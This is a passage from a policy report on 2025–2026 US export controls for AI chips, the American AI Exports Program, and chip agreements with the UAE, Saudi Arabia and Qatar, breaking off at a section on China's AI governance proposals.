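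US export rules now require a supplier to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would need to train a frontier model. The rule applies worldwide and covers local subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

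Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion. Operators must add together sites that share work over a network, so they cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. The rule also covers data centre operators that bought chips for permitted customers and later rent them to Chinese ones, even if the operators were not parties to the original export. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

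The second part adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence. BIS considers that they have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Sales to American-owned companies in these five countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones.

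Data centre operators, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate who their customers are, including whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country indirectly owns them. The rule allows Chinese online shops and social media companies to keep renting chips for systems that recommend products or posts. With that exemption, BIS separates ordinary commercial uses of AI from work that might help a rival, but operators do not have to ask whether a customer's model is dangerous.

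The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, the provision with the clearest safety purpose. The repeal came in the same week that BIS extended its supervision of Chinese customers. The Commerce Department could still restrict a model in other ways, as its June order to Anthropic had shown, but it no longer had a general export rule on the security of advanced weights.

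A scandal at Nvidia affected the timing of the announcement. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive the week before, after admitting a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Stan describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have reached China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

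The scandal probably explains the rule's hurried release more than its contents. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and officials had worried about diversion for years. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's handling of the problem. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, directed and wrote the rule.

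### Diversion and the limits of enforcement

BIS has repeatedly extended its controls to new places because smugglers and intermediaries have moved. After it restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in May 2025 that controls there would push it towards India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Brazil was one of the five additional countries BIS announced 18 months later. This suggests that officials expected smuggling to move in the same way, though it does not establish how many chips had gone through Brazil.

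Intermediaries can be hard to recognise. Chinese companies have used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, a buyer could also have set up several shell companies and bought 1,700 H100s a year through each. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to cut that allowance to about 300 at first.

The November rule makes suppliers and data centres responsible for much of the checking. A supplier needs a licence when it has "knowledge" that a data centre will serve restricted customers above the threshold, so BIS may have to establish what a company knew about a customer's owners or a data centre's future use. Monthly reports help, but the companies that write them also profit from the sales. Requiring licences for more countries lets BIS examine transactions before the chips leave, but it also gives BIS staff more applications to review.

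BIS has given existing data centres a written condition and a deadline, and has threatened to restrict later exports. This gives it more leverage over operators that need more chips than over those that already have enough for their present customers. Whether the data centres comply will be a useful test of that leverage, but it was too early to tell by the start of December 2026. Some companies may also dispute that they did anything wrong, because BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

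Washington has threatened governments too. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible penalties include import restrictions, further licence requirements and additions to the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations. These penalties give host countries good reason to investigate who owns the companies renting their data centres, but no similar reason to check whether the models trained there are safe.

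## The American AI Exports Program

BIS decides who may buy advanced American chips. Another agency in the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration (ITA), helps American companies find customers abroad, and it runs the American AI Exports Program that Executive Order 14320 created. Groups of companies put together full-stack export packages, and American officials offer the approved ones to foreign governments and businesses. The order aims to spread American "governance models" along with the technology, but the program's published terms contain almost no rules for building and using AI safely. They deal mainly with who may sell, and they give foreign buyers hardly any duties beyond those they already have under export law.

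### From the executive order to 33 packages

President Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, the day his administration published America's AI Action Plan. The plan called on the Commerce and State Departments to develop "secure, full-stack AI export packages" with industry. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the packages would bundle standards with the hardware and software. Under the order, the Commerce Secretary was to select the packages, and the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee that the Secretary of State chairs, was to coordinate government finance for them.

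The Commerce Department was supposed to invite proposals by 21 October 2025, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It announced the programme that day, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*, but began with a request for information. In the request, published in the Federal Register, the department asked companies and the public 28 questions, including what conditions "beyond those already required by law" companies should meet in return for federal support, and how far the government should use the programme to promote good technical standards abroad. Respondents could therefore propose safety rules for the packages. The department received 238 comments.

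The call for proposals opened on 1 April 2026, more than five months late, and closed on 30 June. It covered only "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams of companies that offer a package to one or more foreign markets without needing a particular customer. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications, which officials said exceeded their expectations. Former Commerce officials told Politico that the number was far lower than expected, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin.

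The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages on 16 November. INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Several of the 19 lead more than one group. The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, which implied an announcement about two months earlier.

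A second round was due to open on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal. These groups need to supply only the layers of the full stack that the customer wants (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

During 2026 the Trump administration replaced "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", in much of its official vocabulary, and by November the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program. The National AI Center, which the April call had named as the office that would receive applications, was also renamed. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), a web page last changed on 2 October, describes it as the "primary national gateway" for American exports of the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*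 (2026), the November chip rule, refers to "SI semiconductors", and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) uses the new term for a chip agreement.

AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. The official term has no such threshold and covers data-labelling tools and customer-service software. The 33 packages had to cover the same five layers that the order listed in 2025, so the new name does not reflect a new policy on very powerful systems.

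### What Commerce required in a proposal

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required a consortium to offer something in all five layers of the stack, from chips to applications, although a customer could later choose to buy only some of them. For each layer, the company supplying the largest share by value had to be a member. Commerce set no minimum number of members, so a company that was the largest supplier in every layer could apparently apply alone.

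Each consortium had to name an anchor member, which submitted the proposal and dealt with the government for the group. The anchor had to be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and American subsidiaries of foreign companies did not qualify. The anchor also needed experience selling abroad and the capacity to manage deliveries in several countries.

Commerce kept out companies that are based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category aimed mainly at China. Such companies could not be members, subcontractors or local partners. Companies from other countries could join, but the rules on content and ownership differed by layer:

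- Hardware, including cloud services and networking, should have at least 51% American content by value. Commerce could still accept a package that fell short. Applicants also had to disclose any products in this layer from companies of concern, which suggests that some Chinese components could remain if their maker had no direct part in the consortium.
- The owner of a model had to be at least 51% American-owned and controlled. A package could include another country's open-weight model if an American company deployed, adapted and supported it. No Chinese open-weight model could qualify, whoever ran it.
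- Suppliers of data systems, security and applications could not come from a country of concern, but Commerce set no minimum American share.

In exceptional cases, Commerce could let a foreign "national champion enterprise" be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in a package for that company's own country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, a French AI developer, which could supply the models for a package in France while American companies provided the other layers. The Wall Street Journal used a similar term for American companies in November, when it reported that the administration would name Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "national champions" to help them win business from Chinese rivals, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*.

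For the security layer, the anchor member had to describe how the consortium would protect privacy and secure its software and AI systems, and which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones suited to the buyer's market, these measures would meet. Commerce gave two examples from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing cyber risk, and Special Publication 800-53B sets minimum protections for federal computer systems. Both help an organisation keep intruders out and recover from attacks, but meeting them would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

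The Commerce Secretary then decided whether each package was in the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Officials considered whether the proposal met the requirements, how far it served the order's goals, what national security risks it raised and how good its cybersecurity was. The factors had no fixed weights, and officials could approve any number of packages. In general, a proposal had a stronger case if the US government could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a product from a country of concern.

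### Licensing, advocacy and finance

American officials show foreign buyers a list of approved packages, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* calls a "menu". Officials can also introduce the companies behind these packages to foreign governments and lobby for them on particular deals. BIS gives priority to their export licence applications, and the government refers them to federal lenders ahead of other companies. Officials provide these benefits only when they decide that it is in the American interest, and Commerce does not guarantee a licence or a loan.

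Quick licensing became more valuable in November 2026, when BIS extended its licence requirement to five more countries, including Indonesia and Brazil. IFP had named both among the markets the programme should prioritise. American-owned companies can avoid the new requirement by filing reports, so a consortium that runs its own data centre in Brazil may not need a licence, while one that sells the chips to a Brazilian company will. Together, the two policies favour sales in which Americans keep control of the machines.

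Three federal agencies can help with finance. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can buy shares in a project, share its financing, guarantee credit or insure it against political risks such as expropriation and war. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical advice.

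IFP estimated that the Export-Import Bank and the DFC together had about $305 billion to commit over six years. This sum has to cover every kind of project, and leaders of the Export-Import Bank had signalled that they might put all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. Federal loans are therefore unlikely to change what a company like Microsoft does in a rich market. They could matter more to a telecoms company in a poorer country that cannot borrow cheaply.

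Public loans could also carry conditions. Under the call, each lender keeps its own legal powers and lending standards, so the Export-Import Bank could in principle make a borrower meet a security standard before receiving the next instalment. The programme does not require lenders to set such conditions.

### Which rules reach the buyer

The table separates what the April call requires of the American sellers from what it requires of their customers.

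| Subject | Duties of the American consortium | Duties of the foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers from countries of concern | Exclude them as members, subcontractors and local partners | None |
| Cybersecurity | Describe its measures and the standards they meet | None |
| Export controls | Obey existing law and describe how it will comply | Existing law and licence conditions only |
| Tests for dangerous abilities in models | None | None |
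| Reports of accidents or misuse | None | None |
| Limits on how customers use AI | Point out uses that may fall under export controls | Existing law and licence conditions only |

Some other provisions were optional. Officials looked favourably on alignment with NIST guidance, but a consortium could choose a comparable framework. The NIST baselines include procedures for reporting security incidents, so a package that follows them should too. Commerce did not ask companies to send these reports to Washington or to the buyer's government. Applicants could also offer training for local workers, which might pass on American ideas about supervising AI, but Commerce did not specify what the training should cover.

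The ban on Chinese suppliers is the strictest condition, and it has some effect inside the buyer's country because it covers local partners. But it applies only to the package, so a ministry could buy American servers from a consortium and run a Chinese open-weight model on them without breaking any term of the call.

The programme has few enforcement mechanisms of its own. Commerce set out no inspections after a sale and no procedure for removing a package from the programme. If officials learn that the hardware has too little American content, they may contact the companies "to request adjustments". Enforcing a condition on a buyer would require a BIS licence, a loan contract or the supplier's control of a hosted service.

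These terms are much narrower than the aims of 2025. The order mentioned governance models and the White House listed standards as part of the package, but the call has no separate layer for either and mentions standards only in connection with cybersecurity. This may be partly because companies can export without joining the programme. GPPi notes that many already have sales channels that work well. Commerce would have had trouble attracting applicants if it had attached demanding safety rules to benefits it would not guarantee.

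The light terms also give little support to the prediction of fragmentation. A country does not have to replace its own cybersecurity standards to buy a package, because Commerce accepts comparable frameworks. Nothing prevents the country from recognising Chinese safety tests either.

### The case for the programme and its critics

Supporters of the programme want American companies to reach undecided countries before Chinese suppliers do. In a press release from the International Trade Administration (2026), William Kimmitt, who heads the agency, argued that the United States can stay ahead in AI only if it sells the technology to its allies. The usual precedent is 5G, where Huawei equipment became part of many developing countries' networks and proved hard to remove.

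The United States has the stronger products for now. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of domestic demand, and puts American vendors' output at roughly 11 million. But many customers do not need a huge data centre. Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" machines that combine a few chips with open-weight models. Huawei and the software company iFlytek advertise one in nearly 70 countries, though IFP could not tell whether they had sold any abroad. IFP still thought American companies should offer small packages too, and cited a stalled data centre in Kenya as a warning against projects that exceed local demand.

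A government can also do things that a company cannot, such as send diplomats to negotiate over laws that require data to stay in a country. A foreign bank or utility may also want assurances from Washington that no supplier can give.

Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil accepted this strategic case but thought the programme would fail to serve it. In Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, written while the call was still open, they objected that the call named no target countries and left companies to work out which markets mattered to the United States. The call did not define the national interest, and it explained the four factors for judging proposals in fewer than 70 words. They wanted Commerce to publish a priority list of large countries at risk of depending on Chinese technology.

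They are right that the call names no countries. It states a preference for markets where American support could swing a choice against Chinese technology, which gives companies some guidance but would not help one decide between Indonesia and Egypt. GPPi made the same two criticisms in August and added that so much discretion could allow cronyism.

Winter-Levy and Tawil also wanted officials to test for additionality, meaning whether federal support would change the outcome. The first project the government marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already do plenty of business. The November selection does little to show that support will change outcomes. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Such a company may still use the programme to enter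 new markets, but in December it was too early to know whether any package had produced a sale that would not have happened anyway.

Additionality also affects leverage, because a threat to withdraw federal support means little to a buyer who could have made the same purchase without it. The government would have the most leverage over deals that depend on its help, but Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that these are also the deals most likely to become white elephants. It would also have less leverage over countries where China is a serious competitor, since they can respond to an unwelcome condition by buying Chinese products.

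Winter-Levy and Tawil thought the on-demand round was more promising, as long as companies had to name the obstacle blocking a deal and explain how the government could remove it. In the few cases where officials started a deal themselves, the foreign partner would specify what it needed and choose among competing American bids. This would give buyers more say than choosing from ready-made packages.

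### Proposals for guardrails and testing kits

The most detailed plan for attaching rules to the packages came from IFP, in its response to the request for information. It recommended basic security guardrails for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. IFP took as its model the security duties that BIS already places on foreign data centres with validated end user status. Consortia would have to:

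- present plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and incident reporting;
- certify that customers would use priority exports only for approved commercial purposes, and not for military or surveillance work against American interests;
- keep the hardware at the approved site and tell BIS about any change of ownership or suspected diversion;
- keep records and let BIS inspect the site.

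IFP suggested stricter cybersecurity and chips that can report their location for risky destinations, such as known smuggling routes. Washington might also require the host government to act against smugglers before it received a package. Small sales would stay largely free of these rules. Winter-Levy and Tawil supported a shorter list of customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and measures against smuggling.

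IFP's main reason for the guardrails was to protect chips and model weights from China and other adversaries. It also argued on commercial grounds that if companies met strict requirements from the start, a later tightening of export controls would disrupt fewer projects. Still, the plan would have served safety better than the April call does. It would have made model weights harder for anyone to steal, given BIS the right to inspect sites, and banned some uses.

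IFP's second proposal, a "sovereign evaluations toolkit," comes closer to a safety standard. It would give a foreign government the software and hardware to run standard tests on American models itself. The government could check whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards. It could also add its own tests for compliance with local law.

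Developers of closed models would not want to hand over their weights for this, so IFP proposed confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. The tester could run the model on local machines and see its answers but not copy it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, would design the kit and could offer a shared testing platform similar to Inspect, which the British government built.

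The kit would spread American testing methods by making them useful to the buyer. A ministry could run the same tests on Chinese models, so the kit might also help countries that buy from both suppliers hold them to one standard. But a government could ignore the results, and IFP did not propose that a failed test should stop a sale, so the kit would not give the United States any leverage over safety.

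Commerce adopted neither proposal in the April call. The call required applicants to describe their security measures and compliance with export law, which overlaps with the first item on IFP's list, but it included no audit rights, resale limits or incident reports. It also did not mention evaluation kits or CAISI. A consortium could include a kit in its security layer, and Commerce could still add guardrails for on-demand deals or in individual licences.

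IFP also suggested that officials count how many foreign partners adopt American or international standards for AI security, but Commerce did not include such a measure in the call either. Without one, the government will struggle to tell whether the programme is spreading American standards, as the order intends.

### The view from Europe

European governments are mostly not the programme's first target, but they have reasons to care how it develops. GPPi offers two readings of it. In the first, the administration has no clear plan. It felt pressure to respond to good Chinese open-weight models, its departments disagree about how to deal with other countries, and its wish to promote exports conflicts with its wish to control them. In the second, the programme is an aggressive trade policy tool meant to make American technology hard to switch away from. GPPi expects the truth to be a mixture,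 which fits the record so far because the stated aims are ambitious but the terms are vague and came late.

The more worrying possibility for Europe is that Washington could let a country have restricted technology only if it bought American products in every layer. It could also offer concessions on other issues to governments that chose American suppliers over Chinese or domestic ones. GPPi describes both as things the United States might do, but the April call lets customers buy single layers. Requiring purchases in every layer would give Washington leverage over which suppliers countries choose, but would not make the models safer.

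Even without such conditions, the programme's American branding may put buyers off. The order, as quoted by CyberScoop, also aims to secure American "technological dominance". IFP advised officials to avoid that kind of language abroad. Winter-Levy and Tawil point to France, which put its national store of health data on Microsoft's cloud. After years of argument over whether the American government could obtain the data, France moved to a domestic supplier. If European buyers react to government-backed packages in the same way, American companies could lose some existing customers because of the programme.

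The European companies Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens showed interest in the program when Commerce asked for comments in 2025, according to GPPi. The rules let them supply parts of a package in any market, though the exception for national champions applies only in their home markets. GPPi advises governments to decide which layers Europe should build itself and where it can accept dependence on others, and to consider how to help strong European suppliers join the American consortia.

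## The Gulf chip agreements

Washington has asked far more of buyers in the Gulf than it asks of customers under the Exports Program. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the money and energy to run very large data centres, but they need American chips to fill them. Since BIS extended its licence requirement to the Middle East in 2023, they have had to bargain directly with Washington for those chips. The UAE has bargained the longest, and its main AI company changed its suppliers and security practices during the negotiations.

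### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

That company is G42, an Abu Dhabi business that works on technologies from cloud computing to driverless cars. It is part of the corporate empire of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, so a promise from G42 is close to a promise from the state. American intelligence agencies had investigated its dealings with Chinese companies and officials, according to a summary of a New York Times report by the technology publication Digitimes. They worried most about G42's basic infrastructure, which Huawei had allegedly helped to build. An influential US lawmaker called for sanctions.

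In 2023, G42 agreed with BIS to reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in EMEA Tribune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in UAE’s G42, gets board seat*. Late that year, the company announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese equipment, as Middle East AI News reported in *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

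G42 dates the change earlier. In a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024), it "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government and said its commercial strategy since 2022 had been to work with American partners and avoid Chinese companies. One of its executives told the New York Times that talks with Microsoft about replacing its infrastructure began at the end of 2022. If so, the shift began before G42 reached its understanding with BIS. American pressure could still have played a part, because a company that expected to need Nvidia chips had good reason to drop Huawei before anyone required it.

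Outsiders know the understanding only from anonymous accounts. Most of the evidence that G42 kept to it comes from G42 itself and from American officials who supported the arrangement. The White House liked the Microsoft investment that followed because it displaced Huawei, according to Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024).

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

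In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal, according to a New York Times report cited in GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*.

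The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a binding contract between Microsoft and G42, which they drafted in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2025) later explained that both companies must meet or exceed American standards for:

- cybersecurity and physical security;
- export controls and technology transfer;
- data protection and responsible AI;
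- "know your customer" checks, in which a supplier establishes who its customers are before serving them.

The agreement's item on responsible AI is the closest to a safety standard, but the companies have described the agreement only in summary, and Microsoft's summary does not mention tests for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the companies founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with an Abu Dhabi university to promote responsible AI standards in the Middle East and in developing countries. The foundation may spread American ideas about supervising AI, but Microsoft describes no link between the foundation's work and the supply of chips.

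Microsoft is well placed to notice if G42 breaks the agreement, because Microsoft's president sits on G42's board and G42's systems run on Microsoft's cloud. It is less suited to punishing a breach, because it plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and a serious dispute with G42 would put that business at risk.

The arrangement also helped Microsoft get chips. Under the Biden administration, it received licences to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, and it credits the licences largely to its work on meeting the security conditions. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, including the much newer GB300. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) contrasted these shipments with President Trump's statement that Nvidia's best chips would not leave the United States.

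### The Abu Dhabi campus and G42's first licence

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and UAE governments announced a data centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 would build it and American companies would help to run it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE promised strict measures against diversion and tighter customer checks. The campus's computing power was to go only to large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

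The agreement between the governments, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs long. It refers to "robust US security standards" without listing them and sets up a joint working group to monitor progress. According to a White House announcement reported in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. The second promise is commercial and has no bearing on how safely anyone uses AI.

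Washington keeps more control when American companies operate the machines than when the chips are sold outright, because a direct sale gives up "both visibility and control", as IFP puts it. IFP also says the agreements with the UAE took senior American officials a year of intensive work.

G42 also wanted its own chips. Sources told Reuters in May 2025 that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but G42's first licence came six months later and covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The licence depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not publish those requirements, and BIS was still discussing them with G42 when the department announced the approval. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that the first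 chips had arrived.

Meanwhile, G42 had offered a way to monitor chips after a sale. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the Common Operating Picture, a pilot system that uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and every token, the small unit of text that a model processes. American officials could continuously check who was using the chips, which would restore much of the visibility that IFP says a seller loses. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised the system but called it "a voluntary framework", so G42 could apparently stop reporting without breaking a licence condition.

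The system is meant to catch forbidden users, such as a Chinese company working through an intermediary. It might also help with safety if Washington ever required notice of very large training runs, because a record of every job should show when one happens. Neither government has announced such a requirement.

### Licence-free chips from July 2026

BIS loosened the controls considerably on 10 July 2026. Under its new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

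- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI);
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

BIS set no limit on how many chips they can buy. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati firm that invests in AI.

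The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep the approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase, which could refer to where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. G42 had a plan to make the change, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026).

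BIS justified the new treatment by praising the UAE's export control system and mentioning the American export control officer stationed there. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) likewise linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. The same rule lifted several restrictions on supplying Emirati drone and missile programmes.

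### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The Saudi AI company Humain received its first licence in the same November 2025 statement as G42, with the same limit of 35,000 GB300 equivalents and the same unpublished security and reporting requirements. *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* (Middle East AI News) reports that the announcement came during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the two approvals as a precedent for later agreements. The July 2026 changes apply only to the UAE.

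Qatar's agreement is larger. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce said that it would authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The buyers must control physical and remote access to the chips and check their customers' identities. BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". The official text does not require anyone to test models or report accidents.

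Two days later, The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reported that the two governments had also signed an agreement and a memorandum on AI, critical minerals and rare earths.

Morgan Lewis had expected the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf states, but Commerce's terms for Qatar look more like the licences of November 2025, with a fixed number of chips and continuing supervision. The Qatari terms probably give Washington more leverage than it now has over the UAE's approved buyers. If QAI broke a condition in 2027, Commerce could withhold any of the 300,000 chips it had not yet released.

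### Checks and penalties

| Arrangement | Who checks | Published consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| G42's understanding with BIS, 2023 | Not public | Possible "punitive measures", according to press reports |
| Microsoft and G42's assurance agreement, 2024 | The two companies, using industry auditing standards | None |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | A joint working group | None |
| Licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | BIS | None specific to the licences |
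| Rule for the UAE, July 2026 | BIS, which has an officer in the country | None specific to the rule, though G42 and Core42 need a new approval after April 2027 |
| Agreement with Qatar, November 2026 | BIS | None specific to the agreement |

American export law already lets BIS refuse future licences, punish violations or put a company on the Entity List, so each agreement does not need its own penalty clause. The July rule also left in place BIS's existing restrictions on dangerous uses and users, so an approved buyer cannot lawfully pass chips to a forbidden one. The public texts do not specify which breach would bring which penalty, or require BIS to publish what its monitors find. Another government seeking similar terms would have to guess what G42 had to do to get them.

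### Pax Silica

Qatar and the UAE also belong to Pax Silica, a group through which the State Department wants to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Helberg leads it, and the first governments signed its declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). The two Gulf states signed it in January 2026.

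According to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), the declaration's aims include protecting sensitive technologies and reducing dependence on suppliers that might use that dependence for coercion. Its commitments are worded so loosely that a government could do very little and still claim to have kept them. In the text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, members "support" a trusted group of AI developers and "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full stack.

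In June 2026 the United States and its partners issued a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), Bahrain was among the 35 signatories although it had not joined the Pax Silica group. The article does not mention Saudi Arabia. The signatories committed to "pro-innovation" regulation and agreed to explore exporting AI stacks together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a choice of pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

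The statement is one of the few places where Gulf governments have accepted an American view of how to regulate AI, rather than how to guard chips. That view favours lighter rules. A country could still require safety tests and call its policy pro-innovation, but the statement gives it no particular reason to require them.

Pax Silica may become more useful for tracing goods. In August the State Department offered up to $50 million for a platform to verify the origin of chips, minerals and related products and speed up their shipping, starting with a pilot in Panama (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)). G42 has also proposed its chip-tracking system as a model for other members. But membership does not appear to determine who gets chips, since Humain received its licence before the group existed.

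### How much leverage Washington had

The Emirati case has most of the signs of leverage. Washington restricted the chips, reportedly threatened G42, and began to release large quantities only after the company had replaced its Chinese equipment and accepted American supervision. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years building a record as a reliable partner. The Emirati ambassador said of his country's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging." China made too few AI chips to offer the UAE a substitute, which strengthened Washington's position.

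The UAE also had leverage over the United States. It has promised $1.4 trillion to their partnership and helped the United States in a war, which made it harder for Washington to refuse chips. BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 and the armed forces largely for military and commercial reasons.

Supporters of the July rule could argue, with some justification, that leverage is supposed to work by rewarding good conduct. The UAE had improved its export controls, and BIS kept an expiry date for G42. But BIS published no evidence of how well G42 had complied, and another buyer cannot earn the same treatment just by securing its data centres better. If strategic favours can replace supervision of where chips go, a high priority for Washington, they could even more easily replace a safety condition.

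Washington does not seem to have asked for a safety condition. The unpublished parts of the agreements may require some testing, perhaps under "responsible AI", but the conditions that officials chose to announce concern Chinese suppliers, customers and access to chips. A company that replaced its infrastructure, gave an American executive a seat on its board and offered to track every token would probably have agreed to test its most capable models too, which would have been a much smaller concession. The lack of visible safety conditions is therefore better explained by American priorities than by the limits of American bargaining power. BIS will have a good opportunity to add one in April 2027, when the approval for G42 and Core42 expires.

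## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

American officials got the Gulf states to accept detailed conditions in return for chips, but the conditions they announced had little to do with AI safety. Since 2023, China's government has published proposals for how all countries should develop, test and supervise AI, and in July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The proposals include safety measures missing from the published American agreements, such as a shared system for testing risks. However, the proposals are not binding, and they do not make deliveries of Chinese technology depend on what a buyer does.

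### From the 2023 Initiative to a United Nations resolution

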